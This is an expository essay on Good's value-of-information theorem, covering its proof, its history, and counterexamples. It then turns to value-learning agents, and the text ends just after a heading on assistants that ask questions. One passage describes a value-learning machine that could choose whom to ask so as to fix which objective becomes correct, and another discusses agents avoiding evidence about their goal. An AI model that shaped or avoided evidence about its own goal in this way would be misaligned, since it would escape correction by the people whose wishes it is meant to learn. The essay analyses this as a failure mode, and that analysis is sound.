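# Why an agent that learns its goal may avoid or shape evidence about it

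## What does Good's theorem say, and what does it assume?

Good's theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how to choose when some relevant facts are unknown. According to the theorem, if a rational decision-maker can look at a piece of evidence at no cost before she chooses, looking cannot lower the payoff she should expect and will often raise it. The theorem is named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967. It is also called the value of information theorem.

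Most people who meet the theorem take it for common sense. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, call it an "apparent platitude" and argue that it is not one and may even be false. They accept that Good's proof is valid. The problem is its assumptions about the decision-maker, including that she wants the same things before and after she sees the evidence. Some agents that AI researchers study do not clearly satisfy these assumptions, because they start out unsure what their goal is, learn about it from evidence, and act on their best guess in the meantime. Whether such an agent would always want free evidence about its own goal depends on which steps of the proof still hold for it.

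### States, acts and expected utility

Savage (1972) set out the usual vocabulary in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A state is a description of the world that includes everything relevant to the choice. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person choosing, and an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, but no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Using the saucer avoids that risk but leaves a saucer to wash in both states, so it is a small example of taking on extra work to get evidence.

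A utility is a number that measures how much an agent (anyone or anything that makes choices) values a consequence. A probability here measures how strongly the agent believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in the different states, each multiplied by that state's probability. A rational agent picks an available act with the highest expected utility. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts obey a few consistency conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility.

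The theory also needs a rule for learning, and the standard one is conditionalization. After learning E, the agent adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on E. The probability of a state S conditional on E is the probability that S and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who reads a dry forecast. She should now be as confident of rain as she previously was conditional on a dry forecast.

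### A worked example

An agent must choose between two acts, and there are two equally likely states. Act A has a utility of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Act B has a utility of 6 in both. Without more evidence, the expected utility is 5 for A and 6 for B, so the agent picks B.

Now the agent can take a free test that comes out "1" or "2" and is right 80% of the time in either state. Each result has probability 0.5. A result of "1" raises the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.8, and a result of "2" lowers it to 0.2.

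| Test result | Chance of this result | Probability of state 1 afterwards | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 | 6 | A |
| "2" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | B |

Half the time the agent expects 8 and half the time 6, which averages to 7. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the evidence, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. Here it is 7 minus 6, or 1.

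All of the gain comes from cases where the test changes the agent's choice. If the test were right only 55% of the time, a result of "1" would raise A's expected value to 5.5, which is still below B's 6. The agent would choose B whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. The test starts to have value once its accuracy passes 60%, and a perfect test would be worth 2.

The theorem is about what an agent should expect before it looks, so the agent can still end up worse off for looking. One time in ten, the world is in state 2 and the test comes out "1". The agent then takes A and gets 0, when it would have got 6 without the test. Evidence can mislead even when it is true. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely and would stay indoors. She learns, correctly, that it is either sunny or windy, so she goes out. It turns out to be windy, and she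 likes being out in the wind less than staying in.

### The proof

Write EU(a given e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen result e. The expected utility of an act without evidence is the average of these figures over the possible results, each weighted by its probability P(e). The two options then come to this:

> Choosing now: the maximum over acts of [ the sum over results of P(e) × EU(a given e) ]
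>
> Looking first: the sum over results of P(e) × [ the maximum over acts of EU(a given e) ]

The upper line is the maximum of an average, and the lower line is the average of the maxima, which is never smaller. An agent that looks first could still choose the act that gives the upper line's maximum, whatever the result, and would then get exactly the upper line's value. After each result it chooses either that act or one at least as good, so the lower line is at least as large. It is strictly larger if some result with positive probability would make the original choice no longer one of the best.

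Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that can set a different tax regime in each region can do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country, because it can still set the same one everywhere. Savage writes that "the person is free to ignore the observation." He treats observing and then acting as choosing a plan that assigns one act to each possible result. In his example, a shopper can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes of uncertain quality. An observation, such as tasting a few grapes, has five possible outcomes, so there are 1,024 plans. In four of them the shopper buys the same amount whatever the outcome, so the best plan must be at least as good as the best uninformed purchase. With Savage's numbers, the uninformed shopper buys one pound and expects 1 unit of utility. The observation raises that to about 1.26, and knowing the quality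 for certain would raise it to 2.

### Where the theorem came from

The question of the value of evidence predates Good's proof. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to the Cambridge philosophers C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes. In 1921 Keynes asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge, and said he found the question "highly perplexing".

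Frank Ramsey, also at Cambridge, worked out an answer in two manuscript pages in the 1920s but never published it. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reconstructs the argument. Ramsey plotted the expected utility of the best available act against the probability p of some unknown proposition, and showed that under his assumptions the curve bends upward everywhere. An experiment moves p up or down, but the possible new values average out to the old one. Because the curve bends upward, the expected utility averaged over those new values is higher than the expected utility at the old one, and the difference is the value of the experiment.

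In the example above, the curve is flat at 6 until p reaches 0.6, then rises in a straight line to 10. The test moves p from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, where the curve's values are 6 and 8, which average 7. In Ramsey's case, the acts vary continuously, so any relevant evidence shifts the best choice at least a little and has some value. With only two acts, the curve has straight stretches, and a weak test that keeps p on one of them has no value.

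Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who had spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge, was the first to publish a version of the theorem, in the journal *Mind* in January 1931. Her paper is about a person who bets many times on events of the same kind. In Torsell's illustration, the events are flips of coins from a bag in which red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. A bettor who learns each coin's colour before the flip can adjust her bet, which she could not do if she knew only the average for the bag. There is some dispute about how much Hosiasson proved. Pettigrew credits her with the theorem itself and with a more general result, that more informative evidence is never worth less. Torsell finds the same mathematics at the core of her argument and Good's, but reads hers as being about one highly structured betting problem, with assumptions about long-run frequencies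 that it may not need.

Savage proved a form of the theorem in his 1954 book. In a 1967 note, Good answered a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. On one view of probability, a statement has a correct probability relative to any body of evidence. Ayer asked why, on that view, someone betting on a horse should prefer the probability based on more evidence. Good replied that decisions based on more evidence have at least as high an expected utility as decisions based on less.

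Strictly, Good's theorem shows that one should gather free evidence, whereas Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has. Good tried to close the gap by treating a look at one's own records as another observation. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, think he conflated a maxim about gathering evidence with a maxim about using it, and they seem to be right. But the maxim about gathering evidence is the one that matters for an agent deciding whether to ask a question.

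### What the proof assumes

Everything above assumes expected utility theory. Pettigrew describes several rival theories, designed for people who dislike risk or ambiguity, in which the theorem does not generally hold. Even within expected utility theory, the proof needs five more assumptions. Skyrms made several of them explicit, often using films as examples.

The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it involves no loss of money, time or opportunity. In the proof, this means that an act has the same utility in a given state whether or not the agent has looked. An ordinary price can be subtracted from the value of the evidence, so the test in the example is worth taking at any price below 1. Harm that comes from the knowledge itself is harder to handle. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to tell you how the novel you are reading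 ends. Savage considers a patient who could live with some cheer while unsure whether his illness was fatal, but who would find the rest of his life an agony if he were certain of death. Savage would not call that patient irrational for declining to find out.

Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes as Bayesian lore the claim that every supposed exception to the theorem involves a hidden cost of this kind. This defence should be used with some restraint, because if every refusal to look counts as proof of a hidden cost, the theorem rules nothing out. Savage saw this danger and admitted that his own reading of such cases might seem forced.

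Act-state independence is the assumption that neither looking nor acting changes the probability of the states the decision depends on. Without it, the two lines of the proof would use different probabilities, so comparing them would prove nothing. Skyrms illustrates how a test can violate the assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The test was accurate and took no effort, but it used up the match. Savage's formula applies the assumption to acts by giving each state the same probability whichever act the agent is considering. The theorem fails in some theories that let an agent treat its own choice as evidence about the state.

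The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalization, because the proof uses P(state given e) as the agent's opinion after it has seen e. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. If the agent in the worked example expects to read its test backwards in this way, it expects to take B after a "1" and A after a "2", when A is worth only 2. Looking then earns an average of 4, against 6 for not looking, so the agent is right not to look. The standard proof also requires that the agent will learn exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive results, and that this result will be true, a condition that a blurred glance at a dial may not meet.

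Skyrms shows that the proof does not require the agent to update by conditionalization. The agent only needs to trust its future opinions, in the sense that, supposing it will later give a claim a probability of 0.7, it gives the claim 0.7 now. Its present probability for a claim then equals the probability it expects, on average, to have later, so it cannot expect learning to push its opinion in a particular direction on average. Ulysses does not trust his future opinions in this way. He expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he does not think he would be learning anything about the rocks, so he has good reason to avoid hearing it.

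The theorem also assumes that the agent will act well on what it learns. This assumption is called dynamic consistency, and it means that the agent's later choices are those its earlier self would want it to make in that situation. It allows the proof to put the maximum inside the average, since the earlier agent does the averaging and the later one picks the act. Skyrms's counterpart to the prisoner is a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act available. In the worked example, that person would also average 4. The assumption is easy to miss in Savage's treatment, where acts and decisions are "timeless" and the agent settles on a whole plan at once. An agent that decides in two stages can adopt the best plan and later depart from it.

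Finally, the theorem assumes one fixed utility function. The earlier agent uses its utilities to judge whether looking is worthwhile, the later agent uses its own to choose, and the proof writes both with the same symbol. When Schwarz tries to rebuild the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, he explicitly makes a similar assumption, that the agent's basic desires do not change. Suppose instead that taking the test would make the agent in the example prefer A whatever the result. By its original utilities, A is worth 8 half the time and 2 the other half, so looking has an expected utility of 5, less than the 6 it could have had by choosing B at once. The later agent makes no mistake by its own standards, but it is pursuing a different goal, so the earlier agent has no reason to give it better information.

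### Agents that are still learning their goal

A value-learning agent is uncertain which objective is correct, revises its view as it gets evidence, and acts on its current view in the meantime. For example, a machine that keeps house for a couple might not know whether they want the papers on the desk tidied or left alone. It gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can ask the wife, ask the husband, or start work and see whether anyone complains.

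The assumption of a single utility function is the most clearly in doubt. Before it asks, the machine gives equal weight to tidying and to leaving things alone. Afterwards, it will pursue whichever one the answer supports. If the earlier machine judges that future by its equal weighting, it may see its later self as like the agent that came out of the test with a new liking for A. Dynamic consistency is in doubt for the same reason, since the later machine will act on its new objective in ways the earlier machine might not choose.

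A natural repair is to treat the correct objective as one more unknown feature of the state. The machine then has a single utility function, defined over every combination of circumstances and correct objective, and a question about its goal becomes a question about the world. This leaves open whether the proof still holds, but the repair depends heavily on act-state independence, which now requires that the machine's actions not change the probability that a given objective is correct.

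That is plausible if there is a settled fact about what the couple want and the machine can only discover it, but much less plausible if the machine is designed so that someone's endorsement makes an objective correct. Suppose the wife would say "tidy" and the husband would say "leave it", and the machine knows this. It can then choose which objective becomes correct by choosing whom to ask. It can also foresee which way its opinion will move, which an agent that trusts its future opinions in Skyrms's sense cannot do. All this can happen even when asking uses no resources and the machine handles every answer exactly as designed.

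## When can free information hurt an agent whose goal is settled?

Some agents should refuse free information even when they know what they want. A value-learning agent may refuse to ask about its goal for the same reasons, which have nothing to do with uncertainty about the goal. In each case below, the agent's utilities stay fixed and some other assumption of Good's theorem fails.

### Looking that changes the facts

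Suppose you can bet tomorrow that a car has more than 10 gallons of gasoline, and you can start the engine today to read the gauge. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, uses this case to show that a free experiment can be a bad idea, since starting the engine burns gasoline. To add numbers, say the bet wins or loses 1, and you are 90% sure that the tank holds barely more than 10 gallons rather than far less. Betting without looking has an expected utility of 0.8. If starting the engine would take the tank below 10 gallons, you would turn down the bet after reading the gauge and get 0.

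The obvious remedy is to require that the experiment not affect the payoffs, but Pruss found this surprisingly hard to state. If a coin is either fair or double-headed, hearing how the last toss landed only provides information. Asking for an extra toss also causes an event, and without that toss there is no result to be ignorant of. Pruss therefore separates running the experiment from learning its result, and makes three assumptions. First, running the experiment without learning the result leaves the expected utility of every bet unchanged. Second, learning a given result does not change what any bet is worth given that result. Third, learning the result does not change how likely each result is. Running the experiment without learning the result is then as good as not running it, and Good's theorem shows that learning the result is at least as good as not learning it. The argument fails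 if nobody can run the experiment without learning the result, as may be true of some quantum measurements. Pruss does not know whether this gap is deep, but would bet that it is merely technical.

An agent can also refuse free information because looking is a sign of something it does not cause. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque one holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 60% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, an act's value depends partly on what it indicates about the world, so taking one box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $401,000. The experimenter then offers you a look into the opaque box, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. Whatever you saw, you would take both boxes, because that always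 yields $1,000 more. Looking is therefore worth $401,000, less than taking one box without looking, so a follower of this theory refuses. People who judge acts only by what they cause would take both boxes anyway and have no reason to refuse.

### Observations that mislead predictably

In the first of Ahmed and Salow's two counterexamples, looking has no effect on the facts. They use a clock with 60 positions, but Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives a simpler version with four. An unmarked dial has a single hand, which points to 1, 2, 3 or 4. A glance from a distance rules out only the position opposite the true one, so if the hand is at 1, you learn that it is at 4, 1 or 2. You can bet on odd or even, winning 0.4 if right and losing 0.6 if wrong, or decline to bet.

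Before you look, either bet has an expected utility of -0.1, so you decline. If you glance at the clock when the hand is at 1, you are left with three possible positions, two of them even. A bet on even now seems worth about 0.07, so you take it and lose 0.6. You would make a losing bet wherever the hand was, because both neighbours of an odd position are even and both neighbours of an even position are odd. You can work this out in advance, so you are better off not looking.

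Ahmed and Salow argue that you can have evidence without knowing which evidence you have. Only position 1 produces the evidence "4, 1 or 2", so if you knew that was your evidence, you could infer that the hand is at 1. But as far as you can tell, the hand might be at 2, and then your evidence would be "1, 2 or 3". Good's proof requires mutually exclusive results, and these overlap. Philosophers disagree about whether perception works like this. The example also requires you to give each neighbour of the true position a probability above 25%. Someone who gave the true position 80% and each neighbour 10% would gain by looking.

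Das's *The Value of Biased Information* gives an example that does not depend on margins of error. A woman is about to look at a wall and smell it. She is 99% sure that it is red sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red lamp, and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary red wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. If the wall is red sandalwood, she becomes certain of it. If it is white sandalwood, she learns only that it is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood and raises her confidence in red sandalwood to about 99.5%. If it is ordinary red wood, she learns only that it is red, which rules out white sandalwood and raises her confidence by the same amount.

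Her confidence therefore rises in all three cases, although everything she learns is true. Suppose she must choose between 0.9925 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. She now values the bet at only 0.99, so she prefers the certain payment, but after looking she would always take the bet. By her present opinion, that would be a tiny loss, but Das proves more generally that if an agent is sure an inquiry will raise its confidence in some claim, there is some decision for which it should avoid the inquiry. The example assumes that evidence can include facts such as the wall being red. Someone who thinks we learn only how things appear can reject it, because the woman was already certain how the wall would look and smell.

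### Doubts about one's own updating

An agent may also worry that it will respond badly to good evidence. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that even an agent that always conditionalizes should not have the certainty about its own updating that the theorem requires. A person could have a stroke or commit an ordinary fallacy, and an AI agent could malfunction.

In Neth's first example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a fair coin, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She can learn the first result before deciding. That result is irrelevant to the second flip, and if she conditionalizes on it she will decline to bet. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy instead. She would then become 90% confident that the second flip will differ from the first and make a bet with an expected value of -$0.50. Learning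 the first result therefore has an expected value of -ε/2 dollars, which is negative however small ε is.

The information in the first example was useless. In a second example, the coin has an unknown bias, and seeing one head should raise Ann's probability of another to 2/3. That makes a $1 bet on heads at even odds worth 1/3. Ann fears that, with probability ε, she will become overconfident and choose a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is really worth -2. Learning is then worth (1 - ε)/3 - 2ε, so she should refuse if ε is more than 1/7. (Neth has her become 90% confident, but at exactly 90% the two bets look equally good to her, so she must be slightly more confident for the example to work.) The second example seems the better guide to how much self-doubt matters. A small chance of error is a weak reason to avoid evidence unless the evidence is nearly useless or could lead the agent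 into very harmful mistakes.

### Caution about risk and vague probabilities

Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample is about people who dislike risk in a way that expected utility theory does not allow. In the Allais paradox, a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would rather have $5 million if the number is between 2 and 11 than $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. But if we add $1 million to both options for the numbers 12 to 100, the second option pays $1 million for certain, and most people then prefer it.

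Suppose these people can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each choice pay the same. If it is not, the original and modified choices become identical, with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million against a sure $1 million. A person who would then gamble gives up the certain million she preferred in the modified choice, while one who would take the million gives up the gamble she preferred in the original. So in one of the two choices, looking can only lead her to an option she currently rejects.

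Free information can also hurt an agent that lacks exact probabilities for some events. Bradley and Steele describe two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent learns which urn was selected, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from -1 to 3. This widening is called dilation. An agent that always picks the option with the best worst-case expected utility, a rule called gamma-maximin, would then decline the bet and get 0. It would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

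Bradley and Steele find it hard to believe that paying to avoid free evidence could be worthwhile, but they do not want to give up imprecise probabilities. They favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every probability the agent considers possible. They prove that this rule never requires such a payment, though it sometimes permits one, and they note earlier work showing that no rule for imprecise beliefs can do better.

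### Is there a hidden cost?

One defence is that learning is not really free in any of these cases. Wheeler answers with a case of dilation in which it is free. In the example, you think the probability that Germany will win the next World Cup is between 0.1 and 0.9, and you are about to toss a fair coin. Let F be the claim that either Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or Germany loses and the coin lands tails. F has a probability of exactly 0.5, because the coin is fair whatever Germany does.

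You must choose between a bet that pays €1 if F is true and loses €1 if it is false, and a sure loss of €0.50. Before the toss, the bet's expected value is 0, so you take it. If you learn that the coin landed heads, F is true only if Germany wins, so its probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the range is the same if the coin landed tails. The bet's worst-case expected value is then -€0.80, so under gamma-maximin you accept the sure loss. Hearing the result therefore makes you €0.50 worse off by your original reckoning, even though it involves no fee, delay or distress.

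Wheeler's case shows that an agent can lose from free information, but not that a rational agent would, because one could blame the loss on gamma-maximin, a decision rule that others also criticize. A defender of the hidden-cost reply could also count the agent's own later choice as a cost. But that would concede the point, because the theorem was supposed to show that free evidence would not lead to choices that are worse in expectation.

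### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle than Good's. They argue that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely, even if she doesn't learn the answer. For example, if a computer can detect what a coin is made of, she can program it to bet on heads for one material and tails for another, and never find out which material it was. The proof uses Savage's point about the shopper's plans, since the possible programs include "bet on heads whatever the material". The proof doesn't require expected utility theory, only preferences that are consistent enough to rank her options.

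Looking first is useful when it leads the agent to follow the best program for choosing an action from what it sees. For the clock, the best program would bet on odd at odd positions and on even at even ones, but an agent that glances and then decides does the reverse. The Allais bettor learns something true but then departs from the plan she preferred. The same problem arises with the urns, where the plan "bet on black whichever urn it is" is worth exactly 1 under every possible distribution of the marbles. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a general version: an agent using the worst-case rule cannot lose from free information if it can commit in advance to ignoring the signal, but it can lose if it has to act on the signal. Ye likewise argues that more evidence is always at least as good for an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked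 best beforehand.

### Other players

Free information may hurt even an agent that can hold itself to a plan, if other people respond to what the agent knows. Suppose exactly one of two farmers will lose his crop, with equal chances, and the other will earn 100. Before they know who will lose, they can agree to split the money, so that each gets 50. If a free public forecast comes out before they sign and reveals whose crop will fail, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or 0. If the utility of money is its square root, each has an expected utility of 5, compared with about 7.1 under the agreement.

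London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Hirshleifer (1971) with showing that other people's responses to information can reduce welfare. He asked what a whole community should pay an outsider to tell everyone at once which future state will occur. *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes his answer, "NONE", and objects that it depends on assuming people are perfectly economical. *The Two Faces of Information* finds that public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but weakens the insurance they can get by trading risks. When that insurance is the better protection, even free and precise information is bad for society.

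A single informed player can lose too. Wheeler describes a game by Martin Osborne in which a player has one safe option and two risky ones, each suited to a different state. If neither player knows the state, she plays safe and both get 2. If she knows it, and her opponent knows that she does, he expects her to take the risky option that suits the state, so he protects himself and she gets at most 1.5.

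In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) add an AI helper that wants exactly what the player wants. A defender guesses which of two equally likely states is true, or declines to guess, while an attacker chooses L or R. The defender's payoff is listed first.

| Defender | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
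| Declines | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | -10, 0 | -10, 0 |

Without the helper, guessing is too dangerous, so the defender declines, the attacker chooses R and the defender gets 3. If the helper knows the state and can tell the defender privately, it will always do so, because a correct guess is better than declining, whatever the attacker does. The attacker knows this and switches to L, so the defender gets 2.

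In a second game, the helper knows whether the defender is strong or weak but can only speak publicly. An attacker who does not know the defender's strength makes a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. When the defender is strong, the helper gains by proving it, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives a weak defender -10. The defender's average payoff falls to -3.5. In both games, the harm would disappear if the helper could commit in advance to saying nothing. Otherwise, its promise of silence is not credible, because it would want to break the promise once it knew the state.

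### Which of these can a value-learning agent meet?

A value-learning agent can meet all of these conditions. The housekeeping machine might ask the wife about the papers when she has never thought about them, so there is no answer until someone asks, as with Pruss's extra toss. It might hear her reply as imperfectly as the bettor sees the clock, or have good reason to doubt its own updating. Its designers might be unable to justify exact probabilities for each objective, and so give it ranges and a cautious rule that makes it turn down free information, as the urn bettor does. What it learns from the wife might also change how the husband deals with it.

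To separate these failures from those caused by goal learning, we can tell the machine for certain what the couple want, then offer it free information about something else that matters to the task, keeping its sensors, its decision rule and the other people the same. If it still refuses the information, uncertainty about the goal cannot be the whole explanation, and a better sensor or a way to commit to a plan might help. Neither would stop a machine from choosing whom to ask if it receives every answer accurately and gains from the choice.

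## Does the theorem hold when the unknown is the agent's own goal?

Good's theorem holds for an agent that is unsure of its goal if the correct objective is a settled fact that the agent can find out but cannot change. The original proof then applies unchanged, with the objective treated as part of the state.

### The objective as part of the state

Suppose the housekeeping machine has time to either tidy the papers on the desk or clean the kitchen. Tidying has a utility of 10 if the couple want the papers tidied and 0 if they want them left alone. Cleaning the kitchen has a utility of 6 either way. The machine assigns each possibility a probability of 50%, and it can ask a free question whose answer will be right 80% of the time.

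The numbers are the same as in the first worked example, but "state 1" now means that the couple want the papers tidied. As before, the machine's expected value is 6 if it acts at once and 7 if it asks first, so the question is worth 1. Asking helps because half the time the answer leads the machine to tidy.

To put this generally, write θ for an objective, m for an answer, and U(a, θ) for the utility of act a if θ is the correct objective:

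> Acting now: the maximum over acts of [ the sum over objectives of P(θ) × U(a, θ) ]
>
> Asking first: the sum over answers of P(m) × [ the maximum over acts of the sum over objectives of P(θ given m) × U(a, θ) ]

The lower line is never smaller, because an agent that asks can still do whatever it would have done without asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this inequality for an AI assistant that does not know what its user intends. Their proof uses the same reasoning as Ramsey's. They assume that the answer changes only the assistant's beliefs, so the available acts and the utility of each act under each objective stay the same.

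When the unknown is a goal, the theorem depends mainly on two conditions. One is that the agent's later probabilities over objectives must be a true posterior, obtained by conditionalizing on the answer, so that on average they equal its present ones. Suppose instead that any conversation with the wife raises the machine's probability that the goal is tidying to 0.8, whatever she says. The machine would then always tidy after talking to her, even though it had learned nothing from her. Tidying is worth 8 by its later probabilities, which looks like an excellent reason to talk to her, but only 5 by its present ones.

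The agent must also judge each outcome by the objective that is correct in that outcome. If a machine instead scored every future by the equal mixture of objectives it holds today, tidying would always score 5 and cleaning the kitchen 6. Asking would lead it to tidy half the time, for an average of 5.5, so it would rather clean the kitchen without asking. This scoring ignores that the machine mostly hears "tidy" when tidying is right. Cake or Death, a thought experiment about an agent that would rather not learn its goal, depends on dropping one of these two conditions.

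### Learning what one likes

Economists used this approach to describe people long before anyone applied it to AI assistants. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes consumers who learn their own preferences by trying different goods and brands, and it treats the trying as an investment. In the theory, which Cyert and DeGroot introduced in the 1970s, a person's utility function contains an unknown parameter. She assigns probabilities to its possible values and updates them when she enjoys something more or less than she expected.

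Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) gives the example of a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. An apple is worth 1 to her, and a banana is worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. A banana has an expected value of 0.9, so if she is buying a single lunch, she should take the apple. If she is buying three lunches and one banana will show her how much she likes them, she should start with a banana. She then expects 0.9 from the first lunch and 1.2 from each of the others, for a total of 3.3, compared with 3 from three apples. If each banana gives her the right impression only 70% of the time, the advantage of starting with a banana shrinks to about 0.02.

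This approach needs a common scale for utilities under different preferences, which is hard to justify. Houlding shows the difficulty with two options and two equally likely sets of preferences. The options are worth 2 and 4 under the first set, and 1 and 0 under the second, so the second option has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But a utility function represents the same preferences if we multiply all its values by 3. If we do that for the second set, the options are worth 3 and 0 under that set, and the first option has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.

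Good's theorem holds on both scales, since free information is worth at least zero on either one, but how much it is worth depends on the scale. Learning which preferences are correct is worth 0.5 on the first scale and 1 on the second, so an agent cannot work out how much to give up for an answer until the scale is fixed. Houlding would fix it by having the person compare gambles whose prizes include her own preferences, such as getting a banana and being someone who loves bananas. Nobody can play such a gamble, because people cannot choose what they truly like. For a value-learning agent, the designers would have to supply the exchange rate between objectives, and a bad choice could make the agent ask far too many questions or far too few.

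Doubt about the goal can also affect the value of learning ordinary facts. In another of Houlding's examples, a person has two options that lead to different rewards. She values one reward at 1 and the other at 0, but she doesn't know which reward she values or which option leads to it. If all the possibilities are equally likely, learning only where the options lead is worth nothing, because she still doesn't know which reward she values. Learning only which reward she values is also worth nothing, but learning both facts is worth 0.5. If asking each question had even a slight downside, an agent that valued the answers separately would ask neither.

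### Splitting an option into finer ones

The shopper learns how much she likes bananas, but the shop's selection of fruit stays the same. London and Mohseni study people who discover new options while thinking about what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each thinks they must either divide it or fight over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realizes he mainly wants the rind for its zest. They now see several different ways to divide the orange, and giving her the seeds and him the rind is better for both than an unspecified division.

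They call this process value refinement and model it as splitting an act A into two finer acts. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities the agent will assign to the finer acts after reflection, and let q be the probability that doing A without further thought would mean doing the first. Under their reflection principle, the agent's present utility for A equals its current expectation of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂, so it cannot expect reflection to make A look better or worse on average. The agent must also think that u₁ and u₂ might differ, and q must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

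Under these conditions, London and Mohseni prove that refining the best available act before choosing has strictly positive expected value. The proof is that when two values differ, the larger exceeds any mixture of the two, and refining the act lets the agent choose the larger. If dividing the orange is worth 5 to the arborist because it is equally likely to mean something worth 8 or something worth 2, she gains 3 by separating the two and choosing the better one.

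The guarantee of a strict gain comes from the new options. Suppose the arborist learns what each division is worth but cannot choose which one she gets. Dividing the orange is still worth 5, so in this example she gains nothing. In other cases, the information might lower her opinion of dividing enough to make her fight instead. It would then have some value, but Good's theorem already covers that gain. An agent whose list of acts already distinguished every possible division would have no act left to split into new options.

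The reflection principle prevents a loss. If the arborist expected reflection to lower the values she puts on the two divisions to 4 and 2, she would end up with at most 4 (assuming that fighting is worth less) instead of the 5 she has now. If she expected reflection to raise them to 20 and 10, she would gain 15 by the same comparison, but that is no reason to reflect unless she has grounds for thinking that the orange really is worth that much. The principle rules out both cases by assumption, much as the requirement of a true posterior ruled out the conversation that always ended at 0.8.

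The principle may still be too weak. A hypnotist could toss a coin and make the arborist value the seeds at 7 and the rind at 3, or the other way round. The average for each is still 5, so the principle is satisfied and the theorem gives a gain of 2. But if she now thinks that each is worth 5 to her, she will have learned nothing about her values. Skyrms's condition for trusting one's future opinions suggests the stricter requirement that, supposing she will later value the seeds at 7, she should value them at 7 now. London and Mohseni say they have in mind a more precise specification of commitments the agent already endorses, which excludes the hypnotist. But their formula constrains only the average, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a given process of reflection is of the right kind.

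They also extend the result to interactions with other people, where Good's theorem can fail. Two people bargaining over something with two parts both expect to gain from discovering that they care about the parts differently. If each turns out to want only the part the other doesn't, both payoffs can double. They also show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, refinement by one player raises the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium above zero, though it doesn't guarantee that this player is better off. The result requires that refinement might reveal some common interest, which the rules of chess or poker exclude, and that both players have the same beliefs about what refinement may reveal.

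Cyert and DeGroot would describe the arborist as unsure how much she values half an orange. She could find that out without thinking to ask for the seeds. Value-learning agents are usually closer to this case, since they start with a list of candidate objectives and revise the probability of each. The relevant guarantee for them is the extended inequality, which establishes only that asking will not hurt.

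### Assistants that calculate whether to ask

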